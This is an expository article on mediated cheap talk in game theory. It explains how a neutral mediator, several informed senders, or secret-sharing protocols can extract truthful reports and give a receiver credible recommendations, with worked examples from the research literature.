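# How a mediator turns several senders' private information into advice for a receiver

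## The game with a mediator, as defined in the 1980s

Mediated communication is a topic in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Several people, the *senders*, know something about the state of the world that another person, the *receiver*, does not. Only the receiver can act, but the senders care what he does. They report privately to a neutral *mediator*, who turns their reports into a recommendation by a rule he has announced beforehand. The receiver then decides whether to follow the recommendation. As examples of senders, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)*, mention a car seller and the technician who tested the car, two parties that studied the value of a law, and suppliers who describe their goods to an online platform that informs shoppers.

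Because the senders and the receiver may want different things, a sender may gain by lying, and a receiver who suspects this may do better to ignore the advice. The theory determines which rules make the senders willing to report truthfully and the receiver willing to follow the advice, how much she can learn under such rules, and when she does better with a mediator than by talking to the senders directly.

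Most of the ideas behind this game existed by 1974. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), credits John Harsanyi with the general model of games in which players hold different information, and Leonid Hurwicz with asking, in 1972, why anyone would communicate that information honestly. In 1974, Robert Aumann showed that players who receive private but related hints from a random device before they move can sometimes all do better than players who move without it. In one of his examples, which *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) works through, both players expect a payoff of 5 with the device and at most 14/3 in any equilibrium without it. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) combined these ideas by adding a mediator who first asks people for their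 private information and then tells each of them what to do. *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* (Forges, 1986) extended the idea to games with several stages.

### The order of play

The *state* is the fact about the world that determines how good each action is. A *signal* is what one sender privately observes about the state, and it may reveal the state fully or only partly. Before play begins, the mediator announces a *recommendation rule*, which sets the probability that he will recommend each action for every possible list of reports.

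1. Chance draws the state, with probabilities that everybody knows.
2. Each sender privately observes his signal.
3. Each sender privately sends the mediator a report, true or false.
4. The mediator applies the rule to the reports and recommends an action to the receiver.
5. The receiver takes an action, the recommended one or another.
6. Everyone receives a payoff that depends only on the state and the action.

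Because payoffs depend on nothing else, lying does not in itself change a sender's payoff, and no one makes payments. The mediator can keep a sender honest only through the action he recommends. He has no stake in the result, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) note in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that this indifference lets him commit to any rule, since he never has a reason to break it. The receiver cannot commit, so after hearing the recommendation she does whatever is best for her.

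Myerson's lecture gives an example of why the reports have to be private. An object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to its owner and 20 or 100 dollars to a possible buyer, with even odds in each case. The owner is eager if the object is worth 0 to him, and the buyer is eager if it is worth 100 to her. Under the mediator's plan, if both report being eager, they trade at 50 dollars. If only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at 20 dollars if it is the owner and at 80 dollars if it is the buyer. If neither does, they do not trade. An eager owner expects 33.33 dollars from telling the truth and the same from pretending that the object is worth 80 to him, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if he could find out beforehand that the buyer had reported being eager, he would expect 50 dollars from telling the truth and about 67 dollars (5/6 of 80) from lying.

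### Talking without a mediator

The simplest alternative to a mediator is for the sender to speak directly to the receiver, which the literature calls cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what cheap talk can achieve with one sender when the state is a number and nobody can verify the message. They found that in every equilibrium the sender in effect tells the receiver only which interval the number lies in.

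For example, suppose the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action to equal the state, the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher than the state, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one he or she wants. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would add 0.1 to every one of them, and she would stop believing him. But she can believe a vaguer claim, such as "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for all others. When he says "low" she chooses 0.15, the average of the low states, and when he says "high" she chooses 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from either action, so he is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.3 he prefers "low", and above it he prefers "high". He therefore has no reason to lie, and she learns something about the state. With a gap of 0.1 between their wishes,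 though, his messages can never divide the states into more than two intervals.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under further assumptions, the receiver's expected payoff rises as the two players' preferences come closer, provided they play the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that interval equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

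### Communication equilibria

Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, call a player sincere if he reports his private information truthfully to the mediator, and obedient if he takes the recommended action whatever his information. A mediator's rule is a *communication equilibrium* if no single player can gain by being insincere or disobedient while all the others are sincere and obedient.

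In the general version, every player may both hold information and act, so the definition has to exclude combined manipulations, in which a player lies to the mediator and then disobeys the mediator's recommendation. The game with senders and a receiver is simpler because the senders take no action and the receiver has nothing to report. The definition therefore splits into two conditions. *Incentive compatibility* means that no sender gains by misreporting, and *obedience* means that the receiver does best to follow any recommendation she hears. An *outcome* lists, for each state, the probabilities with which the receiver takes each action. It is *implementable* if some rule produces it and meets both conditions.

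The *revelation principle* is the theorem that any outcome the players can reach in equilibrium under some system of reports and messages, they can also reach with a mediator to whom everyone tells the truth and whom the receiver obeys. A mediator could instead collect ratings out of ten and discount them for exaggeration, or give the receiver vague hints and leave the conclusion to her, but such rules make no new equilibrium outcomes possible.

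The proof starts with any such system and one of its equilibria, and constructs a new mediator who simulates them. He asks each sender for his true signal, works out what that sender would have said under the old system, including any exaggeration, and applies the old rule to those messages. This gives him the hint the receiver would have got, and he recommends the action she would have taken on hearing it. If the technicians in the old system always overstated a car's condition by one grade, the new mediator asks for the true grade and adds the extra one himself. As long as everybody reports truthfully and obeys, each action is taken with the same probability as before in every state.

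Suppose a sender who had seen $s$ could gain by telling the new mediator that he had seen $t$. Then he could also have gained in the old system by sending the message that a sender who had seen $t$ would send, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Myerson describes lying to the new mediator as lying to oneself. The receiver may now hear less than before, because several old hints that all led her to buy have merged into the single recommendation "buy". But buying was her best response to each of those hints, so it is still her best response when she knows only that she would have received one of them. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives this argument for any number of senders.

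The principle holds under Nash equilibrium, the standard used in the definition above. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that it can fail in games with several stages under sequential equilibrium, a stricter standard that also requires sensible behaviour after events that should never have happened. The mediator may then need to send messages beyond plain recommendations.

The other limit applies even to a game with one round. The theorem concerns what is possible in some equilibrium, and a rule with a good equilibrium usually has poor ones too. If the receiver ignores the mediator, the senders have no reason to report truthfully, and if their reports are uninformative, she is right to ignore him. In a laboratory test of mediation in conflicts, Casella, Friedman and Perez found that subjects were markedly more sincere towards a mediator, as the theory predicts, but reached peace no more often, even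 when the mediator was a computer running the optimal program. Small departures from full truthfulness reduced the subjects' payoffs only slightly but raised the amount of conflict significantly.

### The two conditions as inequalities

Let the receiver have two actions, 1 (buy, approve) and 0 (do not). Write $\tau(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ for the probability that the mediator recommends action 1 when the senders report $r_1,\dots,r_n$. Write $u_i(a,\omega)$ for sender $i$'s payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$, and $d_i(\omega)=u_i(1,\omega)-u_i(0,\omega)$ for what he gains if the receiver takes action 1 instead of 0. If every sender knows the state, incentive compatibility for sender 1 is

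$$\big(\tau(\omega,\omega,\dots,\omega)-\tau(\omega',\omega,\dots,\omega)\big)\,d_1(\omega)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for all }\omega,\omega',$$

and the same for each other sender, with the false report $\omega'$ in his place. A sender who wants action 1 in state $\omega$ must not be able to raise its probability by a false report, and one who wants action 0 must not be able to lower it. When signals only hint at the state, a sender has to average over everything he does not know. With $s_i$ for his signal and $s_{-i}$ for the others', the condition becomes

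$$\sum_{\omega,\,s_{-i}}\Pr(\omega,s_{-i}\mid s_i)\,\big(\tau(s_i,s_{-i})-\tau(r_i,s_{-i})\big)\,d_i(\omega)\;\ge\;0$$

for every signal $s_i$ and every false report $r_i$.

For the receiver, let $\mu(\omega)$ be the prior probability of state $\omega$, $p(\omega)$ the probability that she hears "1" in that state when the senders are truthful, and $e(\omega)=v(1,\omega)-v(0,\omega)$ her own gain from action 1 over action 0. Obedience is the pair

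$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,p(\omega)\,e(\omega)\;\ge\;0,\qquad \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,\big(1-p(\omega)\big)\,e(\omega)\;\le\;0.$$

If the left inequality holds, she does best to take action 1 on hearing "1", and if the right inequality holds, she does best to take action 0 on hearing "0".

These two inequalities reduce to one. Let the *no-information payoff* $\beta$ be the most the receiver can expect if she hears nothing and always takes the same action, which is the larger of $\sum\mu(\omega)v(0,\omega)$ and $\sum\mu(\omega)v(1,\omega)$. With two actions, she obeys a rule exactly when obeying it gives her at least $\beta$.

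To prove it, note that her payoff from obeying is $V=\sum\mu(\omega)\big(p(\omega)v(1,\omega)+(1-p(\omega))v(0,\omega)\big)$. Subtracting her payoff from always taking action 0 leaves $\sum\mu(\omega)p(\omega)e(\omega)$, the left-hand sum above. Subtracting her payoff from always taking action 1 from $V$ instead leaves the right-hand sum with its sign reversed. So both obedience inequalities hold if and only if $V$ is at least as large as both of these constant payoffs, that is, $V\ge\beta$.

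The only way to disobey "1" is to take action 0, and a receiver who does so and also takes 0 on hearing "0" always takes 0. The 2023 paper by Arieli and colleagues gives the result for any number of senders. The lemma reduces the question of what the receiver believes after each recommendation to one number. It also means that a receiver with two actions would do no better by binding herself to a rule than with a mediator, because the best such rule gives her a payoff of at least $\beta$ and she would obey it without being bound.

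### Why three actions are harder

The lemma fails as soon as there is a third action. The entries below are the receiver's payoffs, taken from a two-player game that Forges and Ray discuss. Here, the second player's moves serve as three equally likely states.

| | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Action B | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Action C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the mediator recommends A in state X, B in Y and C in Z. A receiver who always obeys has an expected payoff of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. Without information, she would expect 8/3 from always taking A or always taking B, and 1 from always taking C. The rule is therefore better for her than no information, but she will not always obey it. When she hears "C", she knows that the state is Z, where A gives her 4 and C gives her 2, so she takes A. This raises her overall expected payoff to 14/3.

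Comparing $V$ with $\beta$ does not test the deviation "take A when told C, and otherwise obey", because that is not a constant action. With three actions the receiver has six ways to swap one recommended action for another, and obedience requires an inequality for each. With $m$ actions it requires $m(m-1)$ inequalities. Forges and Ray's discussion shows that if $V\ge\beta$, a player who had to decide before hearing anything whether to bind herself to the mediator's choice would accept. She may still want to deviate if she is free to choose after hearing the recommendation. In 2022 Arieli and colleagues listed a full description of the implementable outcomes with more than two actions as an open problem for their game, in which two senders both know the state.

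### One seller

Arieli and colleagues open their 2022 paper with an example taken from George Akerlof's market for lemons. A product is good or bad with equal probability. The seller knows which, and wants to sell it either way. The buyer wants the product only if it is good with probability at least 3/4. Payoffs of 1 for buying a good product, −3 for buying a bad one and 0 for not buying fit this threshold. If the product is good with probability $q$, the buyer's expected payoff from buying is $q-3(1-q)$, which is zero at $q=3/4$. With no information, she does not buy and gets 0, because buying would give her an expected payoff of −1.

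Direct talk leads to no sale. Whatever the product's quality, the seller sends whichever message gives the highest chance of a sale, so every message he uses in equilibrium must give the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the buyer would have to believe after each message that the product is good with probability at least 3/4. But her beliefs across messages must average out to the prior, 1/2, so they cannot all be at least 3/4.

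Adding a mediator does not make trade possible. The seller gains from a sale in both states, so incentive compatibility requires the mediator to recommend "buy" with the same probability $t$ whether the seller reports "good" or "bad". The buyer's expected payoff from obeying is then $\tfrac12 t-\tfrac32 t=-t$. By the lemma she obeys only if this is at least 0, so $t=0$. Both would do better if the buyer could see the quality herself. The seller would then make a sale half the time, and the buyer would expect 1/2, her *first best*, which is the payoff of a receiver who knows everything that the senders know.

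*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender in a much stronger position. He chooses a disclosure rule before anyone knows the state, the receiver sees which rule he chose, and the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. Suppose the seller commits to a test that always recommends "buy" when the product is good and recommends it with probability $x$ when the product is bad. After "buy", the buyer believes that the product is good with probability $1/(1+x)$, which is at least 3/4 as long as $x\le 1/3$. The seller chooses $x=1/3$ and makes a sale with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

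Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who faces a judge. The judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor's best investigation leads her to convict 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows exactly how he designed it. In both this example and the seller's, the receiver is certain of the state when she takes the action the sender dislikes, and indifferent between the actions when she takes the one he likes. Because of that indifference, the seller's test leaves the buyer no better off than she would be with no information.

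| One seller | Probability of a sale | Buyer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer sees the quality | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Seller commits to a disclosure rule | 2/3 | 0 |

The mediator can commit as well, so commitment alone cannot explain the gap between 0 and 2/3. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2026) attribute the gap to the fact that the persuader's rule applies to the true state, while the mediator's applies only to a report he cannot verify. If a mediator used the seller's rule, the owner of a bad product would have a 1/3 chance of a sale if he told the truth and a certain sale if he lied, so he would lie. Corrao and Dai proved that, with one sender whose payoff depends only on the action, a mediator can match persuasion only where direct talk already does. A seller who gets nothing from direct talk therefore cannot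 reach 2/3 through any mediator. If a second seller also knew the quality, the mediator could compare their reports and answer "do not buy" when they did not match.

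## Asking several experts directly, 1989–2019

A buyer with two informed sellers can also compare their reports herself. Suppose both sellers know whether the product is good and report to her simultaneously, and she buys only if both say "good". When the product is bad, a seller who lies alone gains nothing, because the other's report already prevents the sale. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and the buyer gets her first-best payoff of 1/2 without a mediator. If the reports differ, she does not know which seller lied, but refusing is still her best action unless she thinks the product is good with probability 3/4 or more.

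This case is easy because both sellers dislike the same action. Research on several senders mostly concerned legislatures, where committees and lobbies want different things. Gilligan and Krehbiel began this research in 1989 with a model of a legislature that hears from senders with different preferences about a single number. They found an equilibrium in which the legislature learns only part of what the senders know. Battaglini (1999) pointed out in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that they had not proved it was impossible for the legislature to learn everything.

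### Two senders who speak in turn

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let two perfectly informed senders speak one after the other, so that the second hears the first. They proved that the receiver never learns everything the senders know. Consulting both senders always helps her if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

The earlier example of a state between 0 and 1 shows why. Let sender 1 want the action 0.1 above the state and sender 2 want it 0.2 above, and suppose the receiver did learn the exact state. In state 0.50, sender 1 could send the message he would send in state 0.55. Sender 2 then chooses among the actions the receiver might take after that message, and one of them is 0.55. When the state really is 0.55, sender 2 chooses that action although he wants 0.75, so no action between 0.55 and 0.95 can be available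 to him. In state 0.50 he wants 0.70, and he again chooses 0.55 because it is the closest action available. Sender 1's lie has moved the action from 0.50 to 0.55, closer to the 0.60 he wants, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

Vaguer messages have the same problem. Suppose the receiver's action jumps from a lower one to a higher one at some state. If both senders preferred the higher action there, then just below the jump sender 1 would send the message for the upper side and sender 2 would confirm it. So at least one sender must be content with the lower action at the jump, and if either is, the less biased one is. The jump must therefore be at 0.3 or lower, and sender 1 would put it at 0.3 if he were alone. A third interval is not possible. The receiver's expected squared error is 0.031 with or without sender 2, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing.

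Now let sender 2 want the action 0.1 below the state. A sender who wants high actions can be precise only about low states, and his intervals widen as the state rises. For a sender who wants low actions it is the other way round. The receiver can therefore rely on each of them at the end of the scale where he is credible:

1. Sender 1 says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, she chooses 0.1.
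2. Otherwise sender 2 says whether it is above 0.8. She chooses 0.9 if it is and 0.5 if it is not.

When the state is 0.2, sender 1 wants the action 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. When the state is 0.8, sender 2 wants 0.7, which is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. Neither sender gains by lying, and the expected squared error falls to 0.019.

Lu (2018), in *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, found the same division of labour in equilibria where senders speak simultaneously and a higher message always raises the action. With many senders, and the state and losses as in this example, the receiver needs only the sender with the smallest upward bias and the one with the smallest downward bias.

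### Reports at the same moment

If neither sender hears the other, the receiver can sometimes learn everything. When both want the action to be higher than she does, she can ask each for the state and act on the smaller report. If the other is truthful, a sender who overstates the state changes nothing, and one who understates it pushes the action further from what he wants. This works however large the biases are, but not if the senders plan together. Battaglini noted that if they agree beforehand to exaggerate, neither loses by keeping to the agreement, and both can gain.

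Opposed senders are harder to handle. Suppose sender 1 wants an action $b_1$ above the state, sender 2 wants one $b_2$ below it, and they report different states, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Either the state is $r_2$ and sender 1 lied, or it is $r_1$ and sender 2 lied. The receiver needs one action that makes the lie unprofitable in both cases. In state $r_2$, sender 1 prefers every action between $r_2$ and $r_2+2b_1$ to the action $r_2$. In state $r_1$, sender 2 prefers every action between $r_1-2b_2$ and $r_1$ to the action $r_1$. The receiver must avoid both ranges, and their lengths add up to $2(b_1+b_2)$.

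If the scale of states is at least that long, the two ranges cannot cover it, and she always has an action outside both. If it is shorter, some pairs of reports produce ranges that do cover it, and at least one sender will lie. So on a scale from 0 to 1, full revelation is possible exactly when $b_1+b_2\le\tfrac12$. Battaglini proved this condition, and Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, extended it to any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the actions that a sender prefers to the truth fill a disc with the true state on its edge. Full revelation is possible unless there are two reports whose discs together cover every available action.

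The answer to a mismatch can look strange. Let both biases be 0.1, and let sender 1 report 0.6 and sender 2 report 0.5. The receiver must avoid everything between 0.4 and 0.7. Having heard 0.5 and 0.6, she has to choose 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, and since she cannot commit, she has to believe that such an action is best for her. (A mediator who cross-checked the reports could simply recommend 0.4, and she could not tell this from an honest 0.4.)

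### Two issues instead of one

When the decision has more than one dimension, the receiver can often avoid mismatches altogether. Battaglini's motivating case was the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the United States House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, and the car industry talked about jobs.

Suppose a minister has to set spending on roads and schools, and the right amounts are 3 and 5. Sender 1 wants to spend 1 more than that on roads, and sender 2 wants to spend 1 more on each. The minister asks sender 1 only for the total and sender 2 only for the road figure. They answer 8 and 3, so she spends 3 on roads and 8 − 3 = 5 on schools.

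If sender 1 claims that the total is 9, roads stay at 3 and schools rise to 6. He wanted 4 for roads and 5 for schools, so the result is 1.41 away from his ideal instead of 1. If sender 2 claims that roads need 4, the total stays at 8 and schools drop to 4. He wanted 4 for roads and 6 for schools, so the result is 2 away from his ideal instead of 1.41. Each sender controls only a quantity on which he and the minister agree.

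In general, the receiver asks each sender how far the state extends in the direction of the other sender's bias. Each sender can then move the action only along a line at right angles to his own bias, and the point on that line nearest to his ideal is the true state. The size of the bias makes no difference. If sender 2 wanted 10 more for each item, 3 and 5 would still be the best he could get with a total of 8. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, because then both answers concern the same quantity. Battaglini therefore concludes in the published version of his paper (2002) that full revelation is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest.

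Battaglini showed that, with quadratic losses, the senders in this equilibrium cannot do better by colluding. The equilibrium also does not depend on what the receiver would believe after an impossible pair of answers, because every pair fits some state.

### What to believe after a mismatch

That last property holds only if the state can be any pair of numbers, including negative ones. Ambrus and Takahashi gave the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Battaglini's method takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. If one of them lies, the two figures can add up to more than the whole budget, and whether the analysts are honest then depends on how the policymaker responds.

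She could give everything to healthcare, which is the worst outcome for both analysts. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that when the set of states is closed and bounded, full revelation is possible for arbitrarily large biases exactly when the set contains such a common worst point. But she would then be abolishing the education and defence budgets because two reports differ by a fraction of a per cent. The definition of equilibrium allows this because mismatched reports never occur in equilibrium, so the receiver's beliefs after a mismatch can be almost anything. Some fully revealing equilibria rest on beliefs that no sensible person would hold.

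Battaglini had tested such beliefs in one dimension by supposing that each sender, with a small probability, sees a random state and does not notice the error. Any pair of reports can then occur, and the receiver has to work out what it implies about the state. Suppose two senders both want higher actions, and they report 0.6 and 0.5. If errors are equally likely for both senders and spread evenly over the scale, the state is about equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, so the receiver chooses about 0.55. She no longer does best by acting on the smaller report, so a sender who sees 0.5 gains by reporting 0.6. Battaglini proved that with such errors, whatever the biases, no equilibrium in one dimension has both senders reporting truthfully and the receiver learning the state. If both biases are large enough, she cannot learn the state from coded reports either.

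Ambrus and Takahashi imposed a related test in several dimensions, requiring the action to be close to both reports whenever the reports are close to each other. On a flat region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no fully revealing equilibrium passes this test unless the senders' biases point in exactly the same direction, even if the biases are small. When the directions differ, the disc has edge points from which every step inward pleases at least one sender, so no nearby action punishes both.

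Consulting several senders can still help despite these results. Ambrus and Takahashi, citing Levy and Razin (2007), report that in many settings with several dimensions, the information a single sender conveys in the best equilibrium approaches zero as the bias grows. They found that with two senders whose biases are not directly opposed, some information gets through under mild conditions however large the biases are, even if close reports must lead to close actions.

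### Gentler punishments

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, answered the objection for a receiver who does not know the size or exact direction of the senders' biases. They assumed that the biases might be arbitrarily large and that the set of available actions is convex (it has no holes or dents). Under a further technical condition on the possible directions of bias, they proved that whenever full revelation is possible, it is also possible with small punishments for small discrepancies.

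They also found a rule that achieves it, which they call the min rule. For each sender, the receiver measures both reports along the direction of that sender's bias and takes the lower value. In the budget example, suppose the left-wing analyst reports 40 per cent for education and 30 for the military, and the right-wing analyst reports 35 for each. The receiver gives 35 to education, 30 to the military and the remaining 35 to healthcare. If the left-wing analyst lied, he gets no more for education than if he had told the truth, and the rest of the budget is further from what he wants. The same goes for the right-wing analyst and the military.

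This is consistent with the negative result for discs, because senders with different biases can share a worst point only at a corner, which the budget triangle has and a disc does not. Meyer and colleagues turned this observation into a test, in which full revelation fails if the direction straight inward from some smooth point of the edge lies strictly between the two biases. In two dimensions, the test determines whether full revelation is possible, even if the receiver is unsure of the biases' directions, provided she applies it to the two possible biases that are furthest apart. Battaglini's method does not work under that uncertainty.

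In one dimension with opposed senders, the objection is stronger. Lu reports that Ambrus and Lu (2014) and Rubanov found equilibria that survive Battaglini's kind of error and come arbitrarily close to full revelation if the scale is long enough or there are enough senders. Meyer and colleagues object that in these equilibria two senders who see almost the same state can still trigger an action far from what either saw. Lu (2017) required robustness to a wider class of errors, which generally leaves only equilibria with a finite number of intervals, such as the three in the example above.

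### Waiting until the reports agree

A receiver who can wait has another way to respond to reports that disagree. In *Wait and See* (Eső and Fong 2008), two senders who know the state report publicly in repeated rounds, and the receiver may act or wait after each one. Everybody dislikes delay. In equilibrium, both senders repeat the true state at short intervals, and the receiver acts as soon as their reports agree. A sender who lies cannot change her action, because the other sender never confirms the lie. Lying only delays the outcome, which hurts him too, so both senders tell the truth and she acts at once. This equilibrium exists for any biases and any set of states.

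The receiver cannot commit to waiting, so she waits after a mismatch only if it is worth her while. It is, because she expects both senders to tell the truth in the next round, a moment later. This is again a belief about an event that never happens in equilibrium, and it requires some trust in a person who has just lied. Still, it is easier to accept than the belief that reports of 0.5 and 0.6 point to 0.4, since two people who know the same fact can agree on it. Full revelation here depends on delay being costly. Eső and Fong note that Ambrus and Takahashi found that, without this cost, even many rounds of talk do not produce full revelation when the biases are large.

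If the senders see the state imperfectly, their honest reports can differ, and the simple version no longer works. Once the receiver has heard two honest reports, she has no reason to wait, so she would not carry out the delay meant to keep the senders honest. Eső and Fong solve this by having the senders hold back some of what they know at first, which gives her a reason to wait. A larger disagreement leads to a longer delay. Under conditions on the players' patience and the size of the biases, the delay shrinks to zero as the senders' signals become exact.

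### Senders who see only signals

Austen-Smith (1993) had already studied senders of this kind, who observe random draws related to the state. In this setting, adding a second sender can make the first less honest. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each sender sees a signal that is "high" with a probability equal to the state and "low" otherwise. A receiver who hears one honest sender chooses 2/3 after "high" and 1/3 after "low". Suppose the sender wants the action to be $b$ above the state. After seeing "low", the sender can raise the action by 1/3 by lying, but this is too large an increase to benefit the sender unless $b$ is more than 1/6, half the increase.

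With two honest senders, the receiver chooses 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how many report "high". A lie moves her action by only 1/4, so a sender gains by lying once $b$ exceeds 1/8. A sender with a bias of 0.15 is therefore honest if she asks him alone, but dishonest if she also listens to an honest colleague. In general, the less one report moves her action, the easier it is for a sender to exaggerate without pushing the action further than he wants.

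Having several issues helps here as well. For that case Austen-Smith could work out only examples, but in them each sender influenced some issues and not others, consistent with what Battaglini later found. In 2004 Battaglini added errors to his own construction. According to a 2007 version of Eső and Fong's paper, each sender in that model sees the state with an independent, normally distributed error, and the receiver has no prior idea where the state lies. The equilibrium still exists, and it approaches full revelation as the errors shrink.

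### A laboratory test

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people find Battaglini's equilibrium. In their experiment, 249 students in New York played in groups of three. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles with 360 positions. Two senders saw the state, and each recommended a point on each circle. The receiver saw the recommendations and both senders' biases, then chose a point on each circle. Because the circles have no edges, no pair of recommendations was impossible. Each player earned $20 if the receiver's choice matched that player's ideal exactly, and $8 less for every 45 degrees between them, with a minimum of $5. Everyone played five rounds in each role and then five more as receiver.

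The three treatments differed only in the directions of the biases, each about 60 degrees in size. In the first, each sender was unbiased on one circle, so the receiver could follow his recommendation there. In the other two, Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases, and she had to combine information from both circles. Suppose that in the third treatment the state is (100, 200), sender X exaggerates by 40 degrees on each circle and recommends (60, 240), and sender Y exaggerates by 60 and recommends (160, 260). They exaggerate in opposite directions on circle 1, so the gap of 100 between their recommendations is the sum of the exaggerations, and in the same direction on circle 2, so the gap of 20 is the difference. The receiver can work out that the exaggerations are 40 and 60 and correct for them.

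The table gives the results for the final rounds. Efficiency is 0 if the receiver does no better than guessing at random and 100 per cent if she always finds the state. The last two columns show how much weight the receiver gives, on each circle, to the gap between the recommendations on the other circle.

| Bias of X, bias of Y (degrees on circles 1 and 2) | Efficiency | Weight in theory | Weight found |
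|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 60), (60, 0) | 77% | 0 | 0.00 and 0.07 |
| (−30, 50), (50, 30) | 56% | −0.44 | −0.11 and 0.02 |
| (−45, 45), (45, 45) | 39% | −0.50 | 0.02 and −0.05 |

Receivers identified the exact state in 58 of 240 cases in the first treatment, but in only 1 of 665 in the other two combined. The failures came mainly from the receivers, who treated the two circles as separate problems and made no use of one when judging the other. Within a circle they were fairly shrewd, trusting the less biased sender more, or taking the least exaggerated recommendation and subtracting something from it. The senders tended to exaggerate in the direction of their own bias, as the equilibrium predicts, and Vespa and Wilson attribute at most half of the lost efficiency to noise in their recommendations.

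Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), whose experiment Vespa and Wilson summarise, also found results consistent with full revelation when each sender was unbiased on one issue. When they changed the possible states and messages so that a sender could produce a pair of reports that matched no possible state, the problem Ambrus and Takahashi had raised, receivers learned significantly less. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever sets the terms of a debate should, where possible, divide it into issues on which one expert has no stake.

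## Replacing the mediator with a long private conversation, 1990–2026

The receivers in the last section heard every sender's message themselves. A mediator gives the receiver only a recommendation, because a receiver who knew more might not follow it. He also keeps each sender from learning what the others reported, since a sender who knew might lie. If the players have private channels and enough time, they can often achieve the same secrecy by talking among themselves.

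Replacing the mediator matters because a neutral one may be hard to find. Gerardi (2002) pointed out in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that a computer does not solve the problem, because someone impartial has to program it. Since 1982, cryptographers have worked on a similar problem called secure multiparty computation, in which several people want to compute a result from their private data without showing one another the data.

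### Counting votes that nobody sees

Suppose three senders each vote yes (1) or no (0) on whether the receiver should buy a product. They agree to count only the last digit of any sum, so 14 counts as 4. Each sender draws two random digits and chooses a third so that the three add up to his vote. He keeps one digit and privately sends one to each of the other senders.

| | Held by sender 1 | Held by sender 2 | Held by sender 3 | Last digit of sum |
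|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 votes yes | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Sender 2 votes no | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sender 3 votes yes | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Subtotal | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Each sender adds up the digits he holds and privately tells the receiver the last digit of the result. She adds 4, 0 and 8 to get 12, and the last digit, 2, is the number of yes votes. She can't tell who cast them, because the three subtotals are random apart from the last digit of their sum. Sender 2 has received a 9 and a 6, but he would have been just as likely to receive them if the others had voted differently. Even if he and sender 1 shared their digits, they would have only the 7 and the 6 from sender 3, which reveal nothing about sender 3's vote without the 8 he kept.

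### From the total to the recommendation

A conversation that tells the receiver more than a mediator would can lead her to reject the recommendation. Suppose a product is good with probability 1/2, and three senders each vote on whether it is good. Each vote is right with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The receiver wants to buy only if the product is good with probability at least 80 per cent. A mediator recommends buying if at least two senders vote yes. Given that recommendation, the product is good with probability 27/32, or about 84 per cent, so she buys. But if she learns that exactly two senders voted yes, the probability is only 75 per cent, and she refuses. The conversation must therefore produce the recommendation without revealing the number of yes votes.

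The senders can do this by applying the rule to the pieces. With the votes written as $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the sum $v_1v_2+v_1v_3+v_2v_3$ is 0 if fewer than two senders vote yes, 1 if two do and 3 if all three do. The sum is odd exactly when the mediator would recommend buying, so the receiver only needs to learn whether it is odd or even.

1. Each sender splits his vote into three random pieces A, B and C, each 0 or 1, whose sum is odd for yes and even for no. He gives B and C to sender 1, A and C to sender 2, and A and B to sender 3. Nobody can read another sender's vote, because he lacks one piece of it.
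2. Multiplying out $v_1v_2$ gives nine products, such as the A of the first vote times the B of the second. Whichever two letters a product contains, at least one sender holds both pieces. The three pairs of votes give 27 products, which the senders divide among themselves by a fixed list. Each adds up his share.
3. Each pair of senders privately agrees on a random 0 or 1, and both add it to their sums. It enters the grand total twice, so it cannot change whether the total is odd, but it disguises the separate sums.
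4. Each sender tells the receiver whether his sum is odd or even. She buys if the three answers together make an odd number.

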